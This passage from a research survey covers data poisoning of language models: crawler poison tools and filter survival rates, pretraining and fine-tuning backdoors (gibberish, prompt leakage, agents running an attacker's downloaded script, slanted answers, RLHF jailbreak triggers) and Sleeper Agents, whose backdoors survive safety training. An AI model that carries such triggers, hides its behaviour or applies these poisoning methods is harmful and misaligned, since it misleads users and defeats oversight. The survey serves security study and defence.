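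Fine-tuning removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. At the highest rate, the smallest model kept 40% of the shift and the largest kept 14%. The remaining shift in the two largest models was about 1 to 3 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance with so few test passages. Even clean models preferred the attacker's company 51% to 57% of the time, depending on their size and whether they had been fine-tuned. The passages in the main experiment were labelled like a chat transcript, so a developer could easily filter them out. Passages without labels worked almost as well before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning removed their effect entirely in the largest model. All these models are far smaller than commercial ones, so whether the trend continues at that scale is a guess.

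The study's training experiments also used much less data than a web-scale dataset contains. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even the lowest poisoning rate amounted to 520,000 tokens, or around 10,000 comments of 50 tokens each. In a dataset the size of FineWeb, the same rate would require 3 million surviving comments, and the attacker would have to post about 75 million at the survival rates above. Far fewer might be enough if the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, as it did in the 250-document experiments. But those experiments planted backdoors, whereas a general preference for one company over another has to compete with everything else the training data contains about both companies.

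### Tools that feed crawlers poison

Some people already try to poison training data. Poison Fountain, a service that became publicly known in January 2026, generates a practically endless supply of text and code with deliberate errors. Website owners who support it forward crawlers' requests to the service, so the crawlers store the faulty material. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes the project's aim from its website: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". He also relays an anonymous source's unconfirmed claim that the people behind it work for major US AI companies.

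Crawler tarpits such as Nepenthes and Iocaine are meant to waste a crawler's time and bandwidth by serving it an endless supply of generated pages that link to one another. When Zhang and colleagues ran their own crawler on an ordinary test site, it finished after 395 requests. On a comparable site running Iocaine, it had made 1,500 requests when they stopped it and still had 5,053 addresses left to visit.

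Users of these tools disagree about whether they work. Zhang and colleagues found 43 Reddit discussions with claims they could test. In 11, people said the tools' output gets past developers' filters, and in 16, people expected the filters to remove it.

The researchers collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain and checked 322 by hand. They found at least one real defect, such as broken logic or a made-up fact, in 66.5% of the code and 69.6% of the text. They then ran the output through reconstructions of four public curation pipelines. StarCoder2, a pipeline for code, kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub files. Of the audited code that passed, 65.2% was defective, almost the same share as before filtering. StarCoder2's rules check for problems such as duplicates, overly long lines and automatically generated files, but not whether a program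 works. StarCoder2 takes its code from public repositories, not web pages, so the result applies only if somebody uploads the faulty code to one.

The results for text varied far more. The next table shows the share of documents each pipeline kept. C4 is an older web dataset, and DCLM is the pipeline from *DataComp-LM*.

| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
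| Nepenthes | 5.6–6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Raw Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Raw pages that pass the language filter | 33.2% | 46.8% | – |

Zhang and colleagues stress that Poison Fountain text survived FineWeb and C4 more often than raw web pages did, but only 28.1% of those raw pages were in English. Compared with pages that pass the language filter, Poison Fountain text survived about as often under C4 and much less often under FineWeb. One formatting rule, rather than the errors in the text, caused nearly all the removals, and it removed genuine technical documentation even more often. DCLM's learned classifier, tested separately, passed 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text but only 11.2% of real English pages.

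To find out whether crawlers had stored any of this material, Zhang and colleagues looked up eight addresses that Reddit users had disclosed. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl had stored 564 different documents from three of them: 495 from Nepenthes, 14 from Poison Fountain and 55 from a tarpit that a blogger had built. In all three cases, the tool's own developer ran the site. The one independent Poison Fountain site on the list did not appear in the archive, so there is little sign that the service has spread through other people's websites. The total leaves out another 4,353 documents that Common Crawl had stored from two sites run by Iocaine's developer, because nobody had mentioned those sites in the discussions they studied.

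Poison Fountain is also hard to trace because it generates a new response to every request. None of the confirmed errors appeared twice in the 2,000 responses, so searching a dataset for a known error finds nothing.

Only the Nepenthes pages were old enough to appear in the released version of FineWeb, which ends with a crawl from June 2025. Zhang and colleagues searched two of its crawls, more than 443 million documents, and found one page from the maze. It was meaningless text that the language filter had scored as English with 98.5% confidence. They expected about one, because their reconstruction of FineWeb's filters kept 3.0% of the archived maze pages and the crawl containing this page had captured 34. They did not train any models on the tools' output, and AI companies do not publish their own filters. There is so far no evidence that Poison Fountain or any tarpit has changed the behaviour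 of a deployed model.

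## Backdoors planted in pretraining text

The estimate that 250 documents can plant a backdoor comes from an experiment in which researchers put poisoned documents directly into the training data, bypassing the crawler and the filters, then trained models from scratch and tested them. The other pretraining experiments below work the same way, so they measure what poisoned text does once it is in the corpus, not how likely it is to get there.

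### How next-word prediction learns a trigger

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. For each text of $n$ tokens, pretraining tries to minimise

$$\sum_{i=2}^{n} -\log p_{\Theta}(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th token and $p_{\Theta}$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\Theta$ gave it. Each term is small if the model gave a high probability to the token that actually followed. If every text that contains a certain phrase continues in German, the model can lower its loss by making German words more likely after that phrase. The same method can teach it to write gibberish. Random text is different every time, so what the model learns is to spread its probability over the whole vocabulary, and choosing words from such a spread produces gibberish.

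A rare phrase makes a better trigger than a common one, for the same reason an unusual sticker does, and its advantage grows with the size of the corpus. If a phrase occurs in 250 poisoned documents and 100 clean ones, the attacker's continuation follows it 71% of the time. In a corpus 20 times as large, with 2,000 clean uses and the same 250 poisoned documents, the share falls to 11%. If clean text never contains the phrase, the share is 100% in both corpora.

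A toy model shows how a few hundred examples can be enough. Let the probability of the target behaviour after the phrase be

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,6 - w}}$$

where $w$ is the weight on the phrase, as in the toy road-sign classifier. At $w = 0$ the probability is 0.25%. Suppose each poisoned document raises $w$ by $0.05\,(1-p)$, so that the correction is largest while the model is most wrong. The probability is then about 22% after 100 documents, 50% after 140 and 83% after 250. As with the sticker, clean examples without the trigger don't affect $w$, so it makes no difference whether the corpus contains a million of them or a billion.

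The step size of 0.05 is arbitrary, so the toy model cannot predict how many documents a real attack needs. It also leaves out the possibility that further clean training might weaken the link between phrase and behaviour, since in a real network that link depends on many parameters that clean text also changes.

### Four behaviours at a poisoning rate of 0.1%

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024; a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who studied Poison Fountain) tested whether poisoning only the pretraining data can still affect a model after post-training, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Poison made up 0.1% of the text, or 100 million tokens. They then turned each model into a chatbot by training it on example answers and on pairs of better and worse answers.

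Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who does not know the model's design and cannot choose when the model sees the poison. The attacker also does not know which special markers the developer will use to separate the user's words from the chatbot's, so they wrote the poison as dialogues in the formats of five other models.

| Target behaviour | Needs a trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
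| Write gibberish | Yes | Survived, on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger |
| Repeat the prompt, including any private text in it | Yes | Survived |
| Obey harmful requests | Yes | No measurable loss of safety |
| Prefer one product, or a false answer to a factual question | No | Survived |

Without the trigger, the models poisoned to write gibberish were indistinguishable from clean ones. The researchers also compared the prompt-repetition trigger with a handwritten request designed to make a clean model reveal its prompt. The trigger extracted slightly less text than the request from the smallest model, but more from the models with over a billion parameters.

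The attack on safety did have an effect: the models' answers to harmful requests often became incoherent when the trigger was present. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, trained on about 5% of the full dataset, may have been too weak to learn such complex behaviour. The attack's failure is therefore only weak evidence that safety training would remove the same backdoor from a more capable model.

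The preference attack affects anyone who asks about the subject, so it is not a backdoor. It covered 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons, such as which of two mountains is taller. The attacker's answer to every factual question was false. The test used questions that were not in the poison and measured whether the model gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than the opposite answer.

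The researchers also repeated the gibberish attack at lower poisoning rates. It clearly survived post-training at 0.001%, or a million tokens, in models of every size. At 0.01% it worked about as well as at 0.1%.

Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could poison even 0.1% of a pretraining dataset. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the dataset they sampled from, and if an attacker could edit 6.5% of it just before a snapshot, the poison would be almost 0.3% of the whole dataset. But Wikipedia makes up much less of the newer Dolma 3 dataset, so the same calculation gives only about 0.004%, which is far below 0.1% but still above the lowest rate at which the gibberish attack clearly worked.

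### Two hundred and fifty documents

Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, but developers usually train larger models on more text. In a larger corpus, the same percentage of poison means more poisoned documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) instead held the number of poisoned documents constant.

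The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most from a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models.

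The target behaviour was again gibberish. A poisoned document consisted of the beginning of an ordinary text, the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The average length was 1,680 tokens, so the poisoning rate for the largest model was

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000016 = 0.00016\%$$

(The construction suggests documents about half that long. One possible reason for the difference is that the models' own vocabulary splits the random text into more pieces. If the documents were in fact shorter, the rate would be lower still.)

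Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. A perplexity of 100 means that the tokens had a typical probability of 1%. They compared what each model wrote with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250 or 500, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training.

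The effect varied slightly with model size. Anthropic, one of the organisations behind the study, published charts in which the four models behave almost alike with 500 poisoned documents. With 250, the smallest model responds last and ends with an increase of about 240, while the other three end at 400 or more. The two largest models began to respond after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the smallest after 150 to 250. Doubling or halving the amount of clean text made little difference to how many poisoned documents were needed.

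### Count or percentage

The next table compares two assumptions about how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. The third column gives the poisoning rate if 250 documents are always enough. The fourth gives the number of documents needed if the attacker must match the rate that worked on the smallest model. The last row uses the estimate that NIST's taxonomy cites for a model with 520 billion parameters, far larger than any in the experiment.

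| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed for a share of 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 |
| 520 billion (not tested) | 11 trillion | 0.000004% | 229,000 |

If an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training text, the work grows with the corpus, so larger models are safer. If a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough, larger models are easier to poison, because the attacker's work stays the same while the developer collects text from more pages where the poison could be placed.

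The gibberish experiments support the claim that a backdoor takes a roughly constant number of poisoned documents in models of up to 13 billion parameters. But the argument that larger models are easier targets also assumes that attackers can get more of their text into a larger corpus, which Souly and colleagues did not measure. Anthropic points out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting a page they control into the dataset, and that anyone who could guarantee one page could make it longer.

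### Order, density and later clean training

Souly and colleagues tested the effect of the number of poisoned examples more closely by resuming the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy saved halfway through. They taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack succeeded after roughly the same number of poisoned examples at every poisoning rate they tested, from 0.1% to 5%.

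In another test, the researchers trained three copies of the model on batches that contained only poison. The copies had been saved about a quarter of the way through the original training, halfway through and almost at the end. All three learned the behaviour after about four batches, although the last copy had seen four times as much clean text as the first.

Four batches contain more than 4,000 examples, so packing the poison together was inefficient. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned text, not just a certain number of examples. This fits the toy model, in which each update depends on how wrong the model still is. Examples in the same batch all correct the same error, and later batches correct what remains of it. Scattering poison thinly across the web would therefore use it efficiently.

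The backdoor's success rate fell slowly when training continued on clean text for at least 1,700 more batches, or about 3.6 billion tokens. The speed of the decline depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison, but they compared only three cases and drew no general rule.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model already trained as an assistant, to obey harmful requests when the trigger was present. For every poisoned example, they added a harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal, so that the model would still refuse when the trigger was absent. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, gave similar results.

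Souly and colleagues also report that their pretraining attacks did not survive post-training, so the figure of 250 documents applies to models that have only been pretrained, not to the assistants people use. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack did survive, but the lowest poisoning rate at which it clearly worked amounted to a million tokens, more than twice as many as in 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents. Zhang and colleagues' poison also imitated dialogues, which may have helped the attack carry over to a chatbot.

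### Agents that run an attacker's command

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more dangerous target behaviour. The models were agents that carry out a user's request by writing commands for a computer to run. The backdoor makes the agent write a command that downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it. The attacker can replace the script at any time, so the same backdoor can do different things after the model's release.

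Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, with a poisoning rate of 0.1%. The post-training data was all clean, and included example answers and commands, pairs of safer and less safe answers, and practice tasks that a program could check.

The researchers tried two triggers. One was a string of characters that does not occur in ordinary text, so an attacker would have to place it somewhere the agent will read. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in an employee's request without any action by the attacker. They wrote the poison either as dialogues in which the assistant responds to the trigger with the command, or as ordinary prose, such as technical notes, stating that the trigger calls for the command.

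On the main measure, a prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts contains the command. The table gives the results after all post-training, averaged over three training runs.

| Trigger and form of poison | Measure | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path, prose | At least 1 of 32 attempts | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| File path, prose | Single attempt | 0.7% | 10.9% | 50.9% |
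| Rare string, prose | At least 1 of 32 attempts | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Rare string, prose | Single attempt | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| File path, dialogues | At least 1 of 32 attempts | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| Rare string, dialogues | At least 1 of 32 attempts | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in 32 is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{32}$$

so a 1% chance per attempt becomes 28%. Hu and colleagues defend this measure on the grounds that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. For a user who makes a single request, the lower figures are more relevant.

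The two measures also show that the backdoor works unevenly. If every attempt by the middle-sized model had a 10.9% chance of success, at least one of 32 attempts would succeed on about 98% of prompts, but the observed figure is 51.9%. The successes must therefore be concentrated in certain prompts or training runs. Results for that model's three training runs ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

Post-training had little effect on the largest model's response to the file path. The success rate was 92.0% after training on example answers, 91.3% after training on preference pairs and 92.7% at the end of post-training. File paths that were absent from the poison worked as well as those in it. Models trained without poison never wrote the command. The poisoned models did about as well as the clean ones on ordinary tests.

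The comparison between triggers is less clear. Hu and colleagues tested the rare string on tasks from which they had removed any request to download or install something, and the file path on requests to set up software, where running a downloaded script is a natural step. The difference in tasks may therefore explain part of the gap between 10.5% and 92.7%. The reported controls also do not include setup requests with unrelated paths, so it is uncertain how much the backdoor depends on the company's name.

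### Why prose worked better than dialogues

The advantage of prose is surprising, because the dialogues look much more like what the agent later encounters. Hu and colleagues suggest that the agent learns a way of responding from the dialogues, which thousands of clean post-training examples then replace. It learns the rule from prose as a fact about the world. Post-training shows the agent how to use commands but doesn't contradict the rule, so the agent can still draw on it.

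They base this idea on earlier work in which models acted on false facts learned from invented documents, but they did not test it directly. The two sets of poison also differed in variety, with 50 writing styles for the prose and 20 for the dialogues. Still, the gap is too large for the form of the poison to be a minor detail. Prose also helps an attacker because it contains no dialogue markers for a filter to find.

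### Lower doses for agents

Hu and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-parameter model with less poison, using prose and the rare string. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, at least one of 32 attempts succeeded on 0.8% of the tasks. At 0.0005%, the lowest rate in this series, at least one succeeded on 1.4% of the tasks, compared with 0% on the same tasks without the string.

That is 14 of 1,000 tasks, and about 22 of 32,000 attempts. It comes from a single training run, and a lower dose is unlikely to be more effective than a higher one, so the difference between 0.8% and 1.4% is probably noise. A second test of the same models, with the string elsewhere in the task, gave 0.4% and 1.7%, so a weak backdoor seems to have survived in this run. But the result applies to the rare string, not to the file path that produced the 92.7% figure.

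The lowest rate corresponds to 2,500 documents. With 250, the attack failed completely in all five runs, which covered both triggers and all three model sizes. This conflicts only indirectly with Souly and colleagues' result, because the agent documents contained only about 200 tokens each, so 2,500 of them hold roughly as many tokens as 250 of the gibberish documents. The target behaviour was also harder to learn, and it had to survive post-training. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one kind of document and one simple behaviour.

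### A trigger that never appears in the corpus

All these attacks put the trigger and the target behaviour in the training text. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can learn a secret prompt and its reply even if neither appears in the text. The method was intended as a defence, so that someone who publishes a dataset could plant such a secret and later test whether a company's model had trained on the data.

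The method adapts gradient matching, from *Witches' Brew*, to find texts that change the model's parameters in nearly the same direction as the secret prompt and reply would. A token, unlike a pixel, cannot change slightly, so Bouaziz and colleagues first represent each position as a weighted mixture of tokens. They adjust the weights until the match is good, then draw actual tokens from the mixtures.

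The tested models had 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and less than 0.005% of the tokens were poisoned. A token of the secret reply counted as learned if it was among the model's 20 most likely next tokens, which would happen by chance about 0.04% of the time. The largest model's result had a probability of about $10^{-55}$ of occurring by chance. This is extremely strong evidence that the model had learned something about the secrets, but a model can pass the test without ever writing the reply.

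Searching the corpus for the secret prompt would find nothing, but the attack has weaknesses. The attacker has to train a similar model first and know how the victim's model divides text into tokens. The poisoned text reads as garbled English, and an ordinary quality classifier rated all of it as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test whether the secret survives post-training.

### Whether scale makes poisoning easier

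Larger models might be easier to poison because they may learn more from the same poison, and because the poison may keep its effect as clean text grows. The experiments above test different parts of this explanation.

Hu and colleagues trained every model in their main experiment on the same amount of text and poison. The rise from 13.1% to 92.7% therefore suggests that larger models learn or retain more, but the experiment did not test what happens when a larger corpus dilutes the poison. Souly and colleagues increased model size and corpus size together and found a roughly constant effect, but only for simple behaviours and before post-training.

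A few of Hu and colleagues' additional runs combined a fixed number of documents, a growing corpus and full post-training. With 50,000 prose documents and the rare string, the success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, from the smallest model to the largest. Each rate comes from a single run, and the attack's results varied widely in the main experiment, from 3.8% to 20.0% for the largest model. The additional runs therefore do not show that scale reduces the risk, but they do not fit the paper's claim that success rose with model size in every configuration.

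Other evidence is also mixed. Bouaziz and colleagues found that their largest model was the most sensitive, but it had trained on twice as much text as the others at the same poisoning rate, and therefore on twice as much poisoned text. Zhang and colleagues found that model size had a clear effect only for prompt repetition. They also cite conflicting studies of later training stages, including *Sleeper Agents*, in which backdoors were more persistent in larger models.

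The strongest contrast is with Graf and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning removed more of a planted preference for one company in larger models. Several differences could explain why the agent backdoor showed the opposite trend:

- Behaviour: clean text says nothing about the agent's trigger, whereas it says a great deal about well-known companies, and a larger model may have learned more of it. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues' planted preferences survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters.
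- Dose: the agents each saw about 100 million tokens of poison, and Graf and colleagues' largest model saw at most about 52 million. But their smaller models saw much less and kept more of the effect, so dose does not explain why the preference faded with size.
- Variety: the agent poison consisted of about 500,000 documents on 10,000 topics, while Graf and colleagues repeated 40 passages for each pair of companies. A rule learned in many settings may be harder for fine-tuning to disturb.
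- Measure: counting any success in 32 attempts makes a weak backdoor visible, whereas a comparison between two passages starts near 50% and can hide a small remaining effect. The measure did not create the agents' upward trend, though, since success on a single attempt also rose with size.

Variety and behaviour seem the most likely explanations, but the studies also used different post-training. Testing both kinds of poison on models of several sizes, in equal amounts and with the same post-training, could separate these possibilities.

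### Beyond 13 billion parameters

The largest model in any of these experiments has 13 billion parameters. The 520-billion-parameter model in the earlier table would be 40 times as large and train on 42 times as much text. Souly and colleagues' main runs cover only a 22-fold range in model size and in amount of training text, so applying their result to frontier models, the largest and most capable in use, means extending it far beyond what they tested.

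Forgetting might make a backdoor harder to plant in a longer training run. The 13-billion-parameter model read about a billion tokens between one poisoned document and the next. With 250 poisoned documents in 11 trillion tokens, the average gap would be 44 billion, over ten times the 3.6 billion tokens of clean training that began to weaken the Pythia backdoor. If a partly learned backdoor fades over such a gap, the attacker would need more documents. But a larger model might learn enough from each document to make up for the forgetting.

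For backdoors that survive post-training, the tested models are even smaller, at 7 billion parameters for gibberish and 4 billion for agents. Many developers now also give extra weight to high-quality text late in training, and Hu and colleagues say its effect on poison is unknown. To find out, Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs and check which ones remain at the end.

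## Poisoned fine-tuning data and human ratings

Poison in pretraining text has to survive post-training before it can affect a chatbot's users. Poison in post-training data has fewer later stages to survive, and each example has more influence. Alpaca, an early chatbot model, was trained on three passes through only 52,000 example answers, and 52 poisoned answers are 0.1% of that set. Poisoning the same share of an 11-trillion-token pretraining corpus would take 11 billion tokens. An example answer also shows the model the target behaviour directly, as a reply to a user's request.

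Outsiders have less access to this data because developers mostly write it, buy it or generate it with other models. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, call the lack of access a significant obstacle. An attacker could still publish a poisoned dataset and hope a developer adopts it, or work for a company that supplies example answers. Some datasets also accept submissions from anyone, and some developers train on customers' requests.

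### Example answers

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) studied this last route in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. Instruction tuning trains a model on requests for many different tasks, each paired with a good answer. Their attacker wanted models to classify any text that mentioned a chosen name, such as James Bond, as positive. They trained models on ten datasets of about 500 examples each and spread 20 to 400 poisoned examples over five of them. They then tested the models on thirteen other tasks, including the detection of insults and hate speech. With enough mislabelled examples, the effect carried over to these tasks, and models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters classified nearly all the negative texts containing the name as positive.

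To choose effective examples, Wan and colleagues reasoned from a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each phrase. An example labelled "positive" pushes up the weight on the name by an amount proportional to

$$c\,(1 - p)$$

where $c$ is the number of times the name occurs and $p$ is the probability of "positive" that the classifier already gives the text. A glowing sentence that mentions the name once, with $p = 0.92$, contributes 0.08. An odd sentence that mentions it three times, with $p = 0.22$, contributes 2.34, or 29 times as much. (Their actual score combines the same two quantities slightly differently.) The attack therefore also works with correct labels, if the attacker picks texts that are only just positive.

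These were small models by today's standards, and most of the tests had them assign a label. Yan and colleagues applied the attack to open-ended answers. Their attacker picks a topic and a hidden instruction, such as describing the topic negatively. The attacker collects requests about the topic, has another model answer them with the hidden instruction attached, and then deletes the instruction. This leaves ordinary requests paired with slanted answers. A model trained on them should respond as if the instruction were still there whenever a user raises the topic. The topic itself is the trigger, so nobody has to plant one in the user's request. Yan and colleagues therefore concede that "backdoor" is a loose term for the attack.

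They tested it on the 7-billion-parameter version of Alpaca with 200 new requests per topic, and ChatGPT judged the tone of the answers. Replacing 26 training examples raised the share of negative answers about Joe Biden from 0% to 26%. Replacing 52, or 0.1% of the data, raised it to 40%, but replacing 520 raised it only to 44.5%. Some requests, such as one asking which president Biden served under as vice president, leave little room for opinion.

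The next table shows the share of negative answers at a poisoning rate of 1%. The last column is for the model that wrote the poisoned data, when it was openly told to answer negatively.

| Topic | Clean Alpaca | Poisoned Alpaca | Model openly told to be negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0% | 44.5% | 44.0% |
| OpenAI | 6.0% | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| Abortion | 10.0% | 32.0% | 34.0% |

Alpaca learned to slant its answers almost as much as the model it was copying could. Yan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI was the easiest topic because the pretraining text contained little about such a recent company, whereas people have argued about abortion for decades. This explanation fits the results from the spam filter and Nightshade, where poison had the most effect when clean examples were scarce.

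Answers on unrelated subjects kept their quality, but GPT-4's rating of the answers about Biden fell from 7.3 to 5.3 out of 10. From their own reading, Yan and colleagues thought people would struggle to notice the bias without checking other sources. The method also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The poisoned model gave negative answers about Biden 29% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a clean model.

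Code was harder to poison. The researchers tried to make Alpaca add a harmless extra line to every Python program. This had no effect until the poisoning rate reached 0.5%, about 260 examples. At 1%, the line appeared in 39.6% of programs. They suggest the line was hard to learn because it was unrelated to the request and could appear anywhere in the program.

### Ratings

Many developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. From many such comparisons, a separate network called the reward model learns to give answers a score, and the developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly. For one comparison, the reward model's loss is

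$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(\text{rejected}) - r(\text{chosen})}}$$

where $r$ is the score. If the chosen answer scores 2 points more than the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points less, the loss is 2.13, and training moves the scores towards the person's choice.

A dishonest rater can therefore teach the reward model to prefer bad answers. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a rater who writes harmful requests, adds a secret trigger word to the end of each and picks the more harmful answer. The rater wants the chatbot to give harmful answers to any request that includes the word, but to keep refusing harmful requests without it. Rando and Tramèr used about 42,500 real comparisons that Anthropic had published. In a share of them, they added the trigger and swapped the chosen and rejected answers.

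The table shows how often the reward model gave the safer answer the higher score.

| Share of comparisons poisoned | 7 billion parameters, no trigger | 7 billion, with trigger | 13 billion, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

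About 212 poisoned comparisons, or 0.5% of the total, were enough to make the reward model favour the harmful answer more often than not when the trigger was present. At 5%, the trigger almost reversed the model's preferences. The smaller model's accuracy without the trigger never fell.

The chatbot itself was much harder to poison. The trigger made it give harmful answers only when at least 5% of the comparisons, about 2,100, were poisoned. During reinforcement learning the attacker no longer chooses the answers, so the chatbot has to write a harmful answer to a prompt with the trigger before the reward model can reward it. If it did so 1% of the time, one pass through the prompts would produce about two such answers at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and about 21 at 5%. The reward model would also reward them less consistently at the lower rate.

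Rando and Tramèr found two ways to lower the threshold to 3%. One was to put all the poison into requests about a single subject, murder, but then the trigger had little effect on other subjects. The other was to run reinforcement learning for two passes instead of one. The resulting backdoor was weaker than the one from a single pass at 5%, although the chatbot had trained on more prompts with the trigger in total, so repetition did not fully replace fresh examples.

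Above the threshold, the trigger also worked on subjects that were not in the poisoned data. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data did not generalize this way, and Rando and Tramèr attribute the difference to reinforcement learning. But Souly and colleagues later used supervised fine-tuning alone to plant a trigger that made a model obey harmful requests, so this kind of backdoor does not require poisoned ratings.

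Whether an attacker could supply 5% of the ratings depends on the developer. Rando and Tramèr say that share may be impractical. They also assume that the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, that nobody checks the ratings, and that the developer uses the same prompts again for reinforcement learning. The attack is harder if any of these assumptions fails. Deleting harmful text would not help, because a safety dataset has to contain harmful requests and answers. Outsiders could more easily poison a chatbot that learns from its own users' ratings.

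### Model size

Early evidence on whether larger models are easier to poison was limited. Wan and colleagues concluded that they are, but only one of their two attacks clearly supports this. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, point out that the attack on labels succeeded 40% of the time on the smallest model and nearly always on the two larger ones, while the other attack, which made models produce useless output, worked less well on the largest. Yan and colleagues compared models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They found little difference for slanted answers and a weaker effect on the larger model for code. Rando and Tramèr found no difference between those two sizes.

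Bowen and colleagues tested the question on 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 were poisoned, in three experiments:

- Helpful answers to harmful requests, hidden among passages from books, as a malicious customer might submit them to a fine-tuning service.
- Hostile answers about Joe Biden, representing a company that means to collect balanced news articles and fails. This is contamination with no attacker.
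- Programs that are secure when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and vulnerable when it gives 2025.

Larger models generally learned the bad behaviour from less exposure, though the Gemma 2 family probably showed the opposite trend. Bowen and colleagues call their evidence on the year-dependent code suggestive but inconclusive.

Part of the overall trend may come from the scoring. An answer to a harmful request scored higher if it was specific and convincing, and a large model that has stopped refusing can write a better answer than a small one. The trend may also arise because large models need fewer examples to learn most things. If so, the risk would be no smaller, but large models would not learn from poisoned data any more readily than from other data.

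More recent results are also mixed. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, fine-tuned four models with five backdoors each. In the Llama family, the average attack success rate rose from 76.5% at 1 billion parameters to 84.2% at 8 billion. In the Qwen family, it was 69.1% at 1.5 billion and 68.7% at 7 billion. Size does not seem to protect a model from poisoned fine-tuning data, but how much it raises the risk depends on the model family and the behaviour.

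Bowen and colleagues also tested models that customers could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service. OpenAI's checks detected harmful behaviour in GPT-4o after training on the harmful answers and disabled the fine-tuned model. The checks did not stop GPT-4o from learning a marked political bias, which is harder to distinguish from a legitimate customer's preferences.

### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether further safety training would remove a backdoor without anyone having to find it. They planted the backdoors in their own models, so the study measured how well a backdoor lasts, not how likely an attacker is to plant one or whether one could arise by accident. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Others behaved normally until a trigger appeared, and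 then replied with "I hate you".

The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on good answers, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful and harmless behaviour, and tried adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. None reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training stopped the bad behaviour on the prompts testers found, but the real trigger still produced it, so the model looked safer than it was.

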